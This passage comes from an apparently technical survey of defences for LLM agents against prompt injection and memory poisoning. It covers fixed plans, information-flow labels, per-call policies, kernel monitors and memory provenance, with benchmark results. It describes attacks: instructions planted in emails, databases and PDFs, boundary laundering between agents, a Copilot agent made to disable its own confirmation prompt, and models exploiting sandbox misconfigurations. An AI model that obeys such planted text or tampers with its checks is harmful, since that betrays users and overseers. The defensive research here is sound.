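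The limit applies to the number of possible courses of action, regardless of how harmful they are. One bit is enough to decide whether the agent makes a payment, so Trident also needs policies. In the caterer example, they allow one payment of up to $5,000, and only to an account in the company's supplier records. The email can influence which approved supplier receives the money but can't introduce a new account.

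On a new benchmark of 45 tasks that depend on what the agent reads, Trident completed 54% to 74% under attack, varying by model. On average, it completed more than CaMeL or any other defence tested. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the actions that the task's policy didn't cover. However, the limits in these runs were too loose ever to take effect, so the completion rates don't show how much work an agent can do under tight limits.

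### Teams of protected agents

Many systems have one agent that delegates work to others, and protecting each agent separately leaves a gap between them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL without its optional data policies. A coordinator received a request to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. It had a database agent to fetch the records and a notification agent to send messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

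The database agent and the coordinator handled the records correctly, as data that their planning models never saw. The coordinator's program then did something like this:

```
notifier("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The notification agent treats any message from the coordinator as its user's request. Its planning model therefore read the summary, including the planted instruction, and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the outsider. Each agent had followed a plan based on a request it treated as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next.

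Careful prompting can't rule this out, because the problem comes from how the agents are arranged. An agent that reads untrusted data must have another agent either below or above it. It can put what it has read into the instructions it gives an agent below, or return a result that the agent above can include in its next instruction. Laundering requires only a user request that calls for such a sequence, and ordinary requests often do.

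Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents separate channels for instructions and data:

```
notifier("Send the summary to Julie on Slack.", data={"summary": summary})
```

The second agent's planning model reads only the instruction, not the summary, although the agent's program can use the summary when it runs. The interpreter enforces this by rejecting any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. It also keeps a record of where each value came from as the value moves between agents, so that policies can apply across all the agents.

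To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
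| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, and those that still worked all succeeded through boundary laundering. The averages depend heavily on two older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added protection. Newer models may still need the fix, because the attacks came from a fixed set that nobody had adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the gap between agents could write an injection to exploit it.

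On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, compared with seven in CaMeL's original test. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one for the strongest two. Most failures had the same cause as in the billing example: the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool had replied. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or equipment and returned something similar, and the coordinator's program continued as if the result were correct. A plan should therefore include a check that each result covers what the program requested.

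CaMeL also needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent. Its planning model writes the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so developers must describe exactly what each tool returns. They only have to do this once for each tool.

### Drift within a task and between tasks

A fixed plan protects well against drift within a single task. The trading agents described earlier made a new decision every quarter, with a growing history of messages and their own past trades in view. A planning model that writes one program at the start has no such history to respond to, so later actions follow from the user's request as directly as the first. Replanning gives up part of this advantage. Trident's planner sees its own earlier proposals and the answers it has received, which can affect its later choices, although they contain no untrusted prose.

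Fixing the plan protects the choice of actions but not every judgement made while the plan runs. If a program asks the quarantined model to pick the best of ten offers, the sellers' descriptions can push that choice towards one brand every time. A safer plan would have the quarantined model extract the prices and ordinary code choose the lowest.

The plan can drift between tasks, because the planning model writes a new one each time from whatever the system gives it. Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example runs on CaMeL, and its developer includes the saved notes with each new request so the user doesn't have to repeat standing preferences. One note, copied from a supplier's message, states that repeat purchases need no new quotes. The planning model treats this as part of a trusted request and leaves out the price comparison, and the interpreter runs the program as written.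 This is boundary laundering again, except that the untrusted text comes through an earlier session instead of another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn of a similar problem with agents that keep their conversation history between calls.

Trident deals with this by treating anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted when the next task begins. The purchasing agent could still use a saved delivery date as data, but its planner would take the rules about quotes only from the user and the master file. ("Limiting what the agent remembers" covers what an agent should be allowed to save.) The master file and the supplier records then need the most protection, because an attacker who gets a false account number into the supplier records can make every later plan pay that account.

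## Labelling data and checking each action

A fixed plan stops an email from adding a payment, but the email can still change the account number in a payment the user asked for. To catch that, software outside the model has to track where each value came from and check every action before it takes effect. Security engineers have called such a checker a reference monitor since the 1970s.

### What a reference monitor must do

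The monitor sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call the model proposes against the policy (the written rules about which actions and data flows are allowed), and the call runs only if it passes. Narisetty and colleagues use three classic requirements for reference monitors as a checklist for agents.

The monitor must check every action. If it checks only the purchasing agent's email tool, and the agent can also run shell commands, an injected instruction can make the agent send data through the shell instead, unchecked.

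It must also be tamper-proof. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode (CVE-2025-53773). The confirmation prompt for commands was a reasonable control, but the agent could edit the settings file that governed it. Instructions planted in a source file or issue made the agent turn off the prompt in that file and then run the attacker's command.

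Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to verify. A short program that compares labels with a list of rules can meet this requirement, but a language model that judges each call can't, because nobody can check how it will respond to every input.

Enforcement belongs outside the model even when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of internal evaluations in which models had exploited configuration mistakes in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The models did not compromise any outside system. Anthropic also deployed a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Microsoft advises designers to plan for a model's own mistakes as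 well as for injections.

### How labels follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Software stores both labels outside the model, so text in an email cannot change them.

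When data mixes, the result takes the stricter label on each count. Suppose the purchasing agent summarises a supplier's email together with its department's budget:

| | Supplier's email | Budget | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Untrusted | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Possible writers | Supplier, Ana | Ana, Ben | Supplier, Ana, Ben |
| Permitted readers | Supplier, Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ana, Ben |

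The summary's label lists all the writers of both documents, but its readers are limited to people who may read both. The summary can therefore go to Ana or Ben but not to the supplier.

Language models make this harder because it is difficult to tell which part of the context influenced an answer. To be safe, FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in its context.

Two rules from Biba's integrity model, another idea from the 1970s, turn these labels into decisions. As Narisetty and colleagues apply them, an agent that reads untrusted data drops to the untrusted level, and an agent at that level can't authorise an action that requires trust. The purchasing agent might run into both rules in a single morning:

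1. The user asks it to deal with the new supplier emails. The request is trusted, so the agent starts at the trusted level.
2. It opens a message that appears to come from Harlow Paper. The email tool labels the text untrusted because an outsider wrote it.
3. The text enters the context, and the agent drops to the untrusted level.
4. According to the message, Harlow has changed banks and is owed £900. The model believes this and calls the payment tool with the new account number.
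5. The call inherits the untrusted label. The policy allows payments only at the trusted level, so the monitor refuses the call and no money moves.

The block applies even if no one recognises the email as false. A second policy in FIDES addresses leaks by letting a call send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This policy doesn't prevent an injection, but it limits what an injected agent can leak.

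### Label creep

The monitor would also have refused the payment if Harlow really had changed banks, and it would refuse every other payment for the rest of that session. Labels get stricter as work goes on, until the agent can do very little, a problem security researchers call label creep. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers, lists label creep among the system's limitations.

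Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost work by hiding data behind variable names, as Willison's two-model design does, but it hides only the data that would lower the agent's level. For example, the model can send a colleague the text of three emails without reading them, so the context stays trusted.

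Sometimes the agent needs one fact from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted prose. This exception is sensible for a calendar entry but not for a payment. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested, so the table doesn't reflect it.

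With label checks on, no attack that broke the policy succeeded, compared with 152 successful injections against the unprotected agent. When values were hidden but labels weren't checked, 21 injections still worked, because the model could retrieve a hidden value and then follow the instructions in it.

Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the payment instructions inside, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up its variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

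### Rules for individual calls

Labels describe where data came from. A policy can also restrict the call itself, which is how Progent works. It keeps a list of rules that allow or deny each tool call according to the tool and its parameters. Rules of this kind for the purchasing agent might look like this, with the first match deciding:

```
deny   place_order   if amount > 500
allow  place_order   if supplier in approved_suppliers
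deny   everything else
```

In the original results, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. An independent test appears in "Testing the design against attackers who adapt". Progent can also run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, so a team can add it without rewriting the agent.

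The hard part is choosing the rules. Xiang and colleagues show how one reasonable rule can both block legitimate payments and allow harmful ones. The rule, CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's `send_money` tool, allows a payment only if the user specified the recipient and the recipient is permitted to see every detail of the call.

Suppose a user writes, "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com." The account number is in the email or its attachment, not in the request, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment. Now suppose the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop. The agent looks up the price online and finds a page where an attacker has planted an instruction that inflates it. Joe is the recipient the user named, so the rule lets the payment through at whatever amount the attacker chose.

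Tightening the rule would block more real bills, and loosening it would let more false ones through. The two examples need different rules: the one for the bill should depend on which source the user pointed to, and the one for the flowers should cover the amount, with a cap or a receipt that someone has checked.

### Setting the rules for each task

*ROPE* adjusts its rules for tool calls to each request. Developers first make a table of every tool that changes something or sends data out, mark the parameters that could do harm, and give each one a default rule. When a task arrives, a language model called the router reads the request, the user's account details and the table, but no outside content. It may change a default to suit the task. The rules are then fixed, and ordinary code checks the value of each marked parameter against them.

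Most of the rules accept a value only if it appears in one of these places:

- the user's request, or the user's own account identity
- content from a sender or service that the user named and the platform has authenticated
- the user's own records, such as past orders

In the last case, ROPE trusts only the fields that the platform filled in. It would accept an order number from the user's purchase history but not the product description beside it, which the seller wrote. The value must also match in full, so trusted text containing `notevil.com` doesn't make `evil.com` acceptable.

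This could solve the problem of the bill from xyz@abc.com, since the user named the sender and the mail system can verify the address. It wouldn't help if someone had broken into that sender's mailbox. It also doesn't solve the problem with the flowers, because an amount the agent works out may not appear in any trusted source.

ROPE cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o-mini agent from 49.6% to 0.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to change their plans. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% without a defence, 18.3% with the rival system DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. When an automated attacker kept rewording its injections, DRIFT's attack success rate on Qwen3-235B rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. Rewording a message doesn't change who sent it, so ROPE's rate barely changed.

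ROPE still blocks some ordinary work. In one test, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone could have written, so ROPE blocked the payment. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something, 83 failed for similar reasons. A list of payees checked and approved in advance would let the agent pay such bills without trusting each new bill.

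### Who writes the policy

A policy written in advance can't list everything a task will need. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent finds the evidence is in a production log the policy doesn't mention, and it must read that log to learn which files to open next. Someone or something therefore has to extend the policy during the task.

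Progent uses a language model to read the results of tool calls and update the rules. Xiang and colleagues point out that this lets an attacker target the model that updates the rules instead of targeting the agent. If the attack succeeds, Progent still checks each call exactly, but against rules the attacker helped to write.

ROPE's router avoids this by never reading outside content, though it can still make mistakes. Over the 60 AgentDyn tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 as the router loosened two default rules and tightened 16. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose to 5.8%. When the researchers ignored every change that loosened a default, no attack succeeded with any router, but the share of tasks completed with the cheaper routers fell to 15–18%. With the defaults alone and no router, the agent completed 25%.

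For tools that move money or send private data, a person should write the defaults and nothing should loosen them automatically. A model can reasonably adjust the defaults for other tools. A team can find out how much work a policy would block by first running it without enforcement. Microsoft's FIDES has a setting that tracks labels but blocks nothing, so the team can study the likely refusals before they affect users.

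### Checking below the tools

All these monitors check tool calls, so they can miss actions when one of the tools is a command line. A single approved command can start other programs that open files and connect to the internet. Kashyap and colleagues' system, Argus, puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because every program has to go through it to open a file or a network connection.

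Argus records what the user typed and derives a list of permissions from it. If the user types "Fix the failing test in this folder", the agent may read and change files in that folder, but may not upload anything to an unknown server. Argus pauses any operation that would send data out, change files outside the working folder or delete files that existed before the session, unless the permissions cover it.

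Argus also tracks sensitive data from one program to the next. Suppose an injected instruction makes one program read the user's cloud password and pass it to a second program for upload. Argus marks the first program when it opens the password file, and the mark spreads to the second. When the second program tries to connect to a server the user never mentioned, Argus stops that program and lets the agent continue its task. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

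Kashyap and colleagues ran 126 attack scenarios five times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. They also ran 43 harmless tasks to count false alarms.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
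| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The main reported result for Argus is an average defence success rate of 74.1%, but that includes attacks the models refused without its help. A fairer measure is the average drop in attack success, which was 28.6 percentage points. Task completion fell by only 0.7 points on average.

No attack switched Argus off, including those written to find and stop it, so it does well on tamper-proofing. It is weak on the requirement that people can verify the monitor, because Argus uses a language model to judge whether an operation fits the user's request when the permissions don't settle the case. Such cases are common when an attack arrives through a web page, a file or search results, because the operations it causes look like normal work. Against these attacks, the defence success rate was between 20% and 47% for every model except Claude Opus 4.7.

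### Checking what leaves through a link

An injected agent can leak private data by putting it in the address of a web page it opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of reputable sites is not enough, because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI's Safe Url checks the exact address instead. A separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, builds an index of public addresses. The agent can open any address in the index automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets. For any other address, the system instructs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches and page visits in its research agent and to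 bookmarks in the Atlas browser.

Safe Url is meant only to stop private data from leaking silently through the address, and doesn't make the page itself trustworthy. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, calls the check a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible, because an attacker may learn something from which public pages the agent opens. The researcher suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. An earlier version of the check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, so it failed the first requirement of a reference monitor, which is to check every action.

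### When the labels are wrong

A monitor relies on the labels it receives, and developers can forget to add them. Microsoft has published conflicting accounts of how FIDES handles missing labels. In its May 2026 announcement, Microsoft said that the system treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but its documentation gives untrusted and public as the default for unlabelled tool results. A team should set the default itself and test it by having an unlabelled tool return some text and confirming that the agent can no longer make a payment.

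Even the safer default protects only integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads payroll records, FIDES treats the salaries as public and may let the agent post them on a public page. Developers therefore need to label tools that read private data before connecting them to an agent.

Users can also cause errors by pasting untrusted text into their messages. FIDES normally treats the user's message as trusted and public, and ROPE accepts any value that appears in it. If a user pastes a supplier's email into the chat and types "deal with this", the supplier's account number counts as part of the user's own instruction. A separate box for pasted material, which the software labels untrusted, would help users who remember to use it. Saved notes raise the same problem across sessions (see "Limiting what the agent remembers").

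Even correct labels don't catch information that leaks through the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of planned redundancies and books a meeting room only if a certain team is on the list. The booking contains no secret text, but anyone who can view the room calendar learns something about the list. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because that would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. The timing and size of messages can also leak information, and FIDES doesn't cover those leaks either.

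### Attacks that use only permitted actions

The hardest attacks for a monitor are those in which the hijacked agent does nothing the policy forbids. Across all the models and both benchmarks in ROPE's main tests, 51 attacks succeeded, and none of them broke its guarantee about where values come from. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. One user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague, Alice, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. ROPE approved the message because the user had named Alice, and the text of a message can be almost anything. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive detail depend entirely on content that an attacker could write.

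Kashyap and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from Argus's guarantees. If a user asks for changes to a file and an injected instruction makes the agent write something false in it, the kernel records a permitted edit to a permitted file.

Goal hijacking can consist entirely of actions that pass individual checks. The purchasing agent's favoured supplier is on the approved list, the account number comes from company records and each order is under £500, so a monitor that checks orders one at a time approves them all.

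A monitor can do better if it keeps a history of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues note that policies can cover the whole sequence of actions as well as the latest one. The purchasing agent's policy could require three quotes and also send the next order to a manager once one supplier has received 60% of the month's spending. Such rules catch only the patterns that someone anticipated. An agent would still pass if it asked for three quotes but described the job in terms that suit one supplier. A reviewer would have to compare its requests over several months to notice.

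## Limiting what the agent remembers

The purchasing agent drifts because its notes carry suppliers' claims from one session to the next. A designer can limit what the agent saves and what effects a saved item can have.

### How one injection becomes permanent

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company taking on a new supplier. An attacker has put payment instructions in the supplier's onboarding PDF, with a note that they apply only until 30 June.

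1. On 30 May, the user asks the agent to review the PDF, and the agent reads the instructions.
2. The agent condenses them into a supplier preference and leaves out the end date.
3. The memory system stores the preference.
4. On 13 July, the user asks the agent to process an invoice, and the memory system retrieves the preference.
5. The agent sends the payment to an obsolete account.

In July the harmful instruction comes from memory and not from the invoice, so a filter on incoming documents has nothing to catch.

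Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. The agent later retrieved it in 76.1%, acted on it in 53.7% and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. Some cases are easier for the attacker than an attack through a web page would be, because the content arrives through the user's own channel.

Much of the harm comes from summarising, which can erase who made a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of conversations that differ only in who made a claim. For example, the user mentions living in Seattle in one conversation, and a third party reports it in the other. Both can end up in memory as "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's own statement should allow the agent to update the user's profile.

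One study tested seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some outside claims gained authority that their source did not have. The remaining combination avoided this only by saving none of the outside claims. On average, the agents saved 26.0% of the claims that the user had never endorsed, and about two thirds of those saved claims gained authority.

Summaries also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products a passing remark that Alice had been promoted. Both recorded every time that Alice had administrator clearance. A store that kept the original wording never did. Agents then granted access because of this statement, usually regardless of the source it named. Adding "probably" stopped two of five models from granting access and made the others do so less often.

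This can happen without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The agent still granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other. Preserving the original wording helps with honest mistakes like this one, but it doesn't stop an attacker who writes with confidence.

### Choosing what to keep

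Notes are only one kind of persistent state. The table lists the main kinds and a reasonable starting point for each.

| State | How an attacker's words get in | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The agent takes notes on what it reads | Software records the source, outside facts expire, and they can't authorise actions |
| Summaries of long contexts | One summary mixes outside text with the user's rules | Delete at the end of the task, and take the rules from the master file |
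| Working files | The agent copies text from emails and web pages | Use a separate folder for each task, keep old versions, and treat the files as untrusted when the agent reopens them |
| Settings | An injected instruction makes the agent edit them | Read-only for the agent |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's maker changes them after approval | Keep the approved version, and block the tool if the description changes |

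Keeping nothing is the safest choice, and it suits an agent that answers unrelated questions. Expiry limits how long a planted item stays in memory, where a later request could trigger it. Settings and tool descriptions can usually be read-only, since few agents need to change them. For notes, the designer can restrict what the agent writes, for example by letting it save a price or a date but no free text. A team can also have a person approve each new memory (see "Deciding when a person must approve").

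Restricting use is more flexible, because the agent can keep an outside fact but can't act on that fact alone. For rollback, the team must keep dated copies of the state for longer than a slow attack takes.

### Isolating the working context

An injected instruction can do harm even before it is saved to memory, because it stays in the context and the model rereads it at every step. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded in tasks with four rounds of tool use. They succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Later instructions succeeded less often partly because fewer actions remained to hijack.

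AgentSys keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent states which fields it wants back, such as a list of colleagues' names and email addresses.
2. The tool's full output goes to a temporary worker agent with its own context. The worker doesn't receive the user's request.
3. The worker fills in the fields. If it tries to use another tool that changes or sends something, a separate model compares the call with the user's request, without reading any tool output.
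4. If that model refuses the call, another model deletes anything in the output that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.
5. Software passes the completed fields to the main agent and discards the worker's context.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. Isolation alone, without the checks in steps 3 and 4, cut it to 2.19%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.5% to 56.1%. The full system completed 64.4%. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, blocked every attack but completed only 30.0% of ordinary tasks. AgentSys completes more tasks than CaMeL because its main agent can still choose each step after seeing the previous result.

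But this protection is less strict than CaMeL's, because a text field can still contain an instruction and the software checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. Isolation also doesn't restrict what the main agent saves. If a worker extracts an account number from a supplier's email and the main agent stores it, the agent has stored an unverified claim from the supplier.

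### Tying authority to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes recording the origin of each memory when the agent writes it. Software determines the origin from the channel the information came through and ignores any claims in the text about its source. A memory from the user or an approved tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer, and outside text cannot support an action.

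The label has to survive three ways in which outside text can come to look trustworthy:

- The agent paraphrases it in a note. The note inherits the untrusted label.
- A trusted tool repeats it. The tool's output is untrusted if anything that went into the tool was.
- Several planted memories agree with one another. Untrusted memories don't count as confirmation, however many there are.

A supplier may really have changed banks, so the agent needs a legitimate way to use the new account number. Louck's system accepts the number if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm it. Otherwise, the user can approve that exact payment, and the approval works only once.

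Louck reproduced four published memory attacks on eight models. None of the 1,152 attempts succeeded with this defence, compared with 38.2% without it. The agents completed the same number of harmless tasks in both conditions. In a separate test, removing the origin labels made attacks succeed as often as they did with no defence. Removing the confirmation step let no attacks through, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

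The result depends on the labels being right. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, although requiring a third source stopped them. The defence also covers only actions, and poisoned memories still often biased the agents' answers. The defence would not stop the purchasing agent from recommending a supplier whose own messages had praised its punctuality.

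Assigning the labels doesn't have to take much work. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify the message that mainly supported each memory, then used ordinary code to turn the sender's role into a label. With these labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%.

### Matching memories to the details of an action

A monitor also has to track which memory an action relies on. Suppose the user has confirmed Harlow Paper's delivery address, and a planted note gives a new account number for the same company. A monitor that checks only for a confirmed memory about Harlow would allow a payment to the attacker.

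In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a firewall that matches each important argument of a tool call, such as an account, recipient or web address, to the memories that contain it. If several memories match, the firewall uses the trust level of the least trusted one. It then compares that level with the risk of the action. Memories from outside sources are enough for looking something up, but sending, buying, deleting or changing a password requires a memory that the user has confirmed.

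No unauthorised high-risk action got through in the main tests, and actions the user confirmed still worked. In one test of 3,680 web pages, two filters that looked for suspicious wording missed 61% and 69% of attacks.

Xu and colleagues also deliberately damaged the firewall's records. When 20% of the source information was missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. Forged records were more dangerous. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of actions were marked as less risky than they were, 11.2% succeeded. These records therefore need the same protection as the master file.

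### Screening and ranking memories

Screening memories when the agent saves them can miss ordinary false statements that contain no instructions, though it would be a simpler defense. Karunanidhi (2026) tested such statements in *Utility Under Attack*. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, and a planted conversation gives the number as 15. Adding 360 such memories, 1.2% of the total, reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening system that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections accepted all 360, because nothing in their text shows that they are false.

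Screening works better on memories that look malicious. In *HEAMS* (2026), a language model checked memories both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them, which cut the share of poisoned answers from 60.0% to 11.4%. But *MemForm* (2026) tampered with how agents form memories from their experience and found that the best existing defence lowered attack success by only 8.2 percentage points on average.

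Karunanidhi's memory system also ranked memories by trust. It gave each one a score:

score = w₁ × similarity to the question + w₂ × trust + smaller terms

Outside content had a trust score of 0, and the user's own conversations had a score of 0.7. Ignoring the smaller terms, an outside memory outranks one of the user's when its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × w₂ / w₁, where w₁ is the weight on similarity and w₂ is the weight on trust. With the default weights, that threshold was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted statements used the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by about 0.32, so they easily outranked the user's memories. Accuracy was 31.7%, statistically no better than with no defence.

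Raising the weight on trust moved the threshold to 0.7 × 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.544, and accuracy rose to 47.5%. However, this setting blocked almost everything from outside sources. In a test with no attacker, where the correct answers came from outside sources, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material can be untrusted, but hasn't tested the idea. The limit would have to be strict. The system retrieved 15 memories per question and the attack planted three, so even a 20% limit would have let in all three.

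### What enforcement costs

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured how much these protections interfere with the work of a simulated office assistant over 60 sessions. The 150 planted items for each model included false payment details and standing instructions to send material to an outsider. In one version, the model could see a label on each memory but could ignore it. In another, software also stopped untrusted memories from starting an action unless the user approved. The last three columns come from runs without planted items and show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

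| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, labels shown | Attacks, labels enforced | Completed, no defence | Completed, labels shown | Completed, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
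| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Visible labels were nearly enough for four of the models, but a designer still shouldn't rely on them, because the next version of a model may treat labels differently. Under enforcement, every successful attack on Llama went through a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When that user approved half of them, the attack success rate rose to 15%.

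Every model completed 86% of requests under enforcement because of how Motwani built the test. Of the 105 requests, 15 were the first to depend on a particular outside fact, and each of those required one exchange with the user. The system then stored the answer as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. The number of these exchanges therefore grows with the number of different outside facts the agent relies on, and an agent that pays the same 20 suppliers every month would soon stop asking.

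Showing labels without enforcing them hurt the more cautious models more because of how the system merged memories. It combined the user's answer with untrusted entries on the same subject and labeled the result untrusted. When that merged entry later expired, the agent asked the user again. With Gemini, 80 of 155 exchanges were about something the user had already answered. Software should therefore never merge trusted and untrusted memories.

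The attacks in this test were simple and did not adapt to the defence. The simulated user also knew every correct answer, but a real user might copy the false account number from the attacker's email.

### Cleaning up after an attack

Suppose a reviewer discovers in March that the favoured supplier's October message was an attempt at manipulation. Deleting the agent's note about the message won't undo most of the damage, because the agent has since summarised the note, turned the summary into a purchasing preference and placed orders based on that preference. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that contamination can also return from search indexes and copies.

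Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six existing memory systems after someone had deleted or corrected an item or changed a tool. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected material remained in use. Their own method works in four steps:

1. Follow the recorded links from the bad item to everything the agent derived from it.
2. Withdraw all of that material at once, so the agent can't use it during the repair.
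3. Rebuild what the remaining sources can support.
4. Return each rebuilt item to use only after it passes a check and everything it depends on has been repaired.

This left no invalid material in use, as long as the links were complete, but it also lost a great deal. After deletions, only 22.4% of the potentially repairable items were restored on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more.

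Some of that material may not have needed withdrawing, because a conclusion can be sound even if one of its sources was bad. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), using a more selective set of links left 44–45% of the derived memories unchanged and still repaired 97–100% of the wrong ones.

The repair method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a derived item if an unaffected source also supports it, and reruns only the steps needed to correct the agent's last answer. In 150 test cases, this corrected 85.3% of the answers, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. But the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% after the language model's broader repairs.

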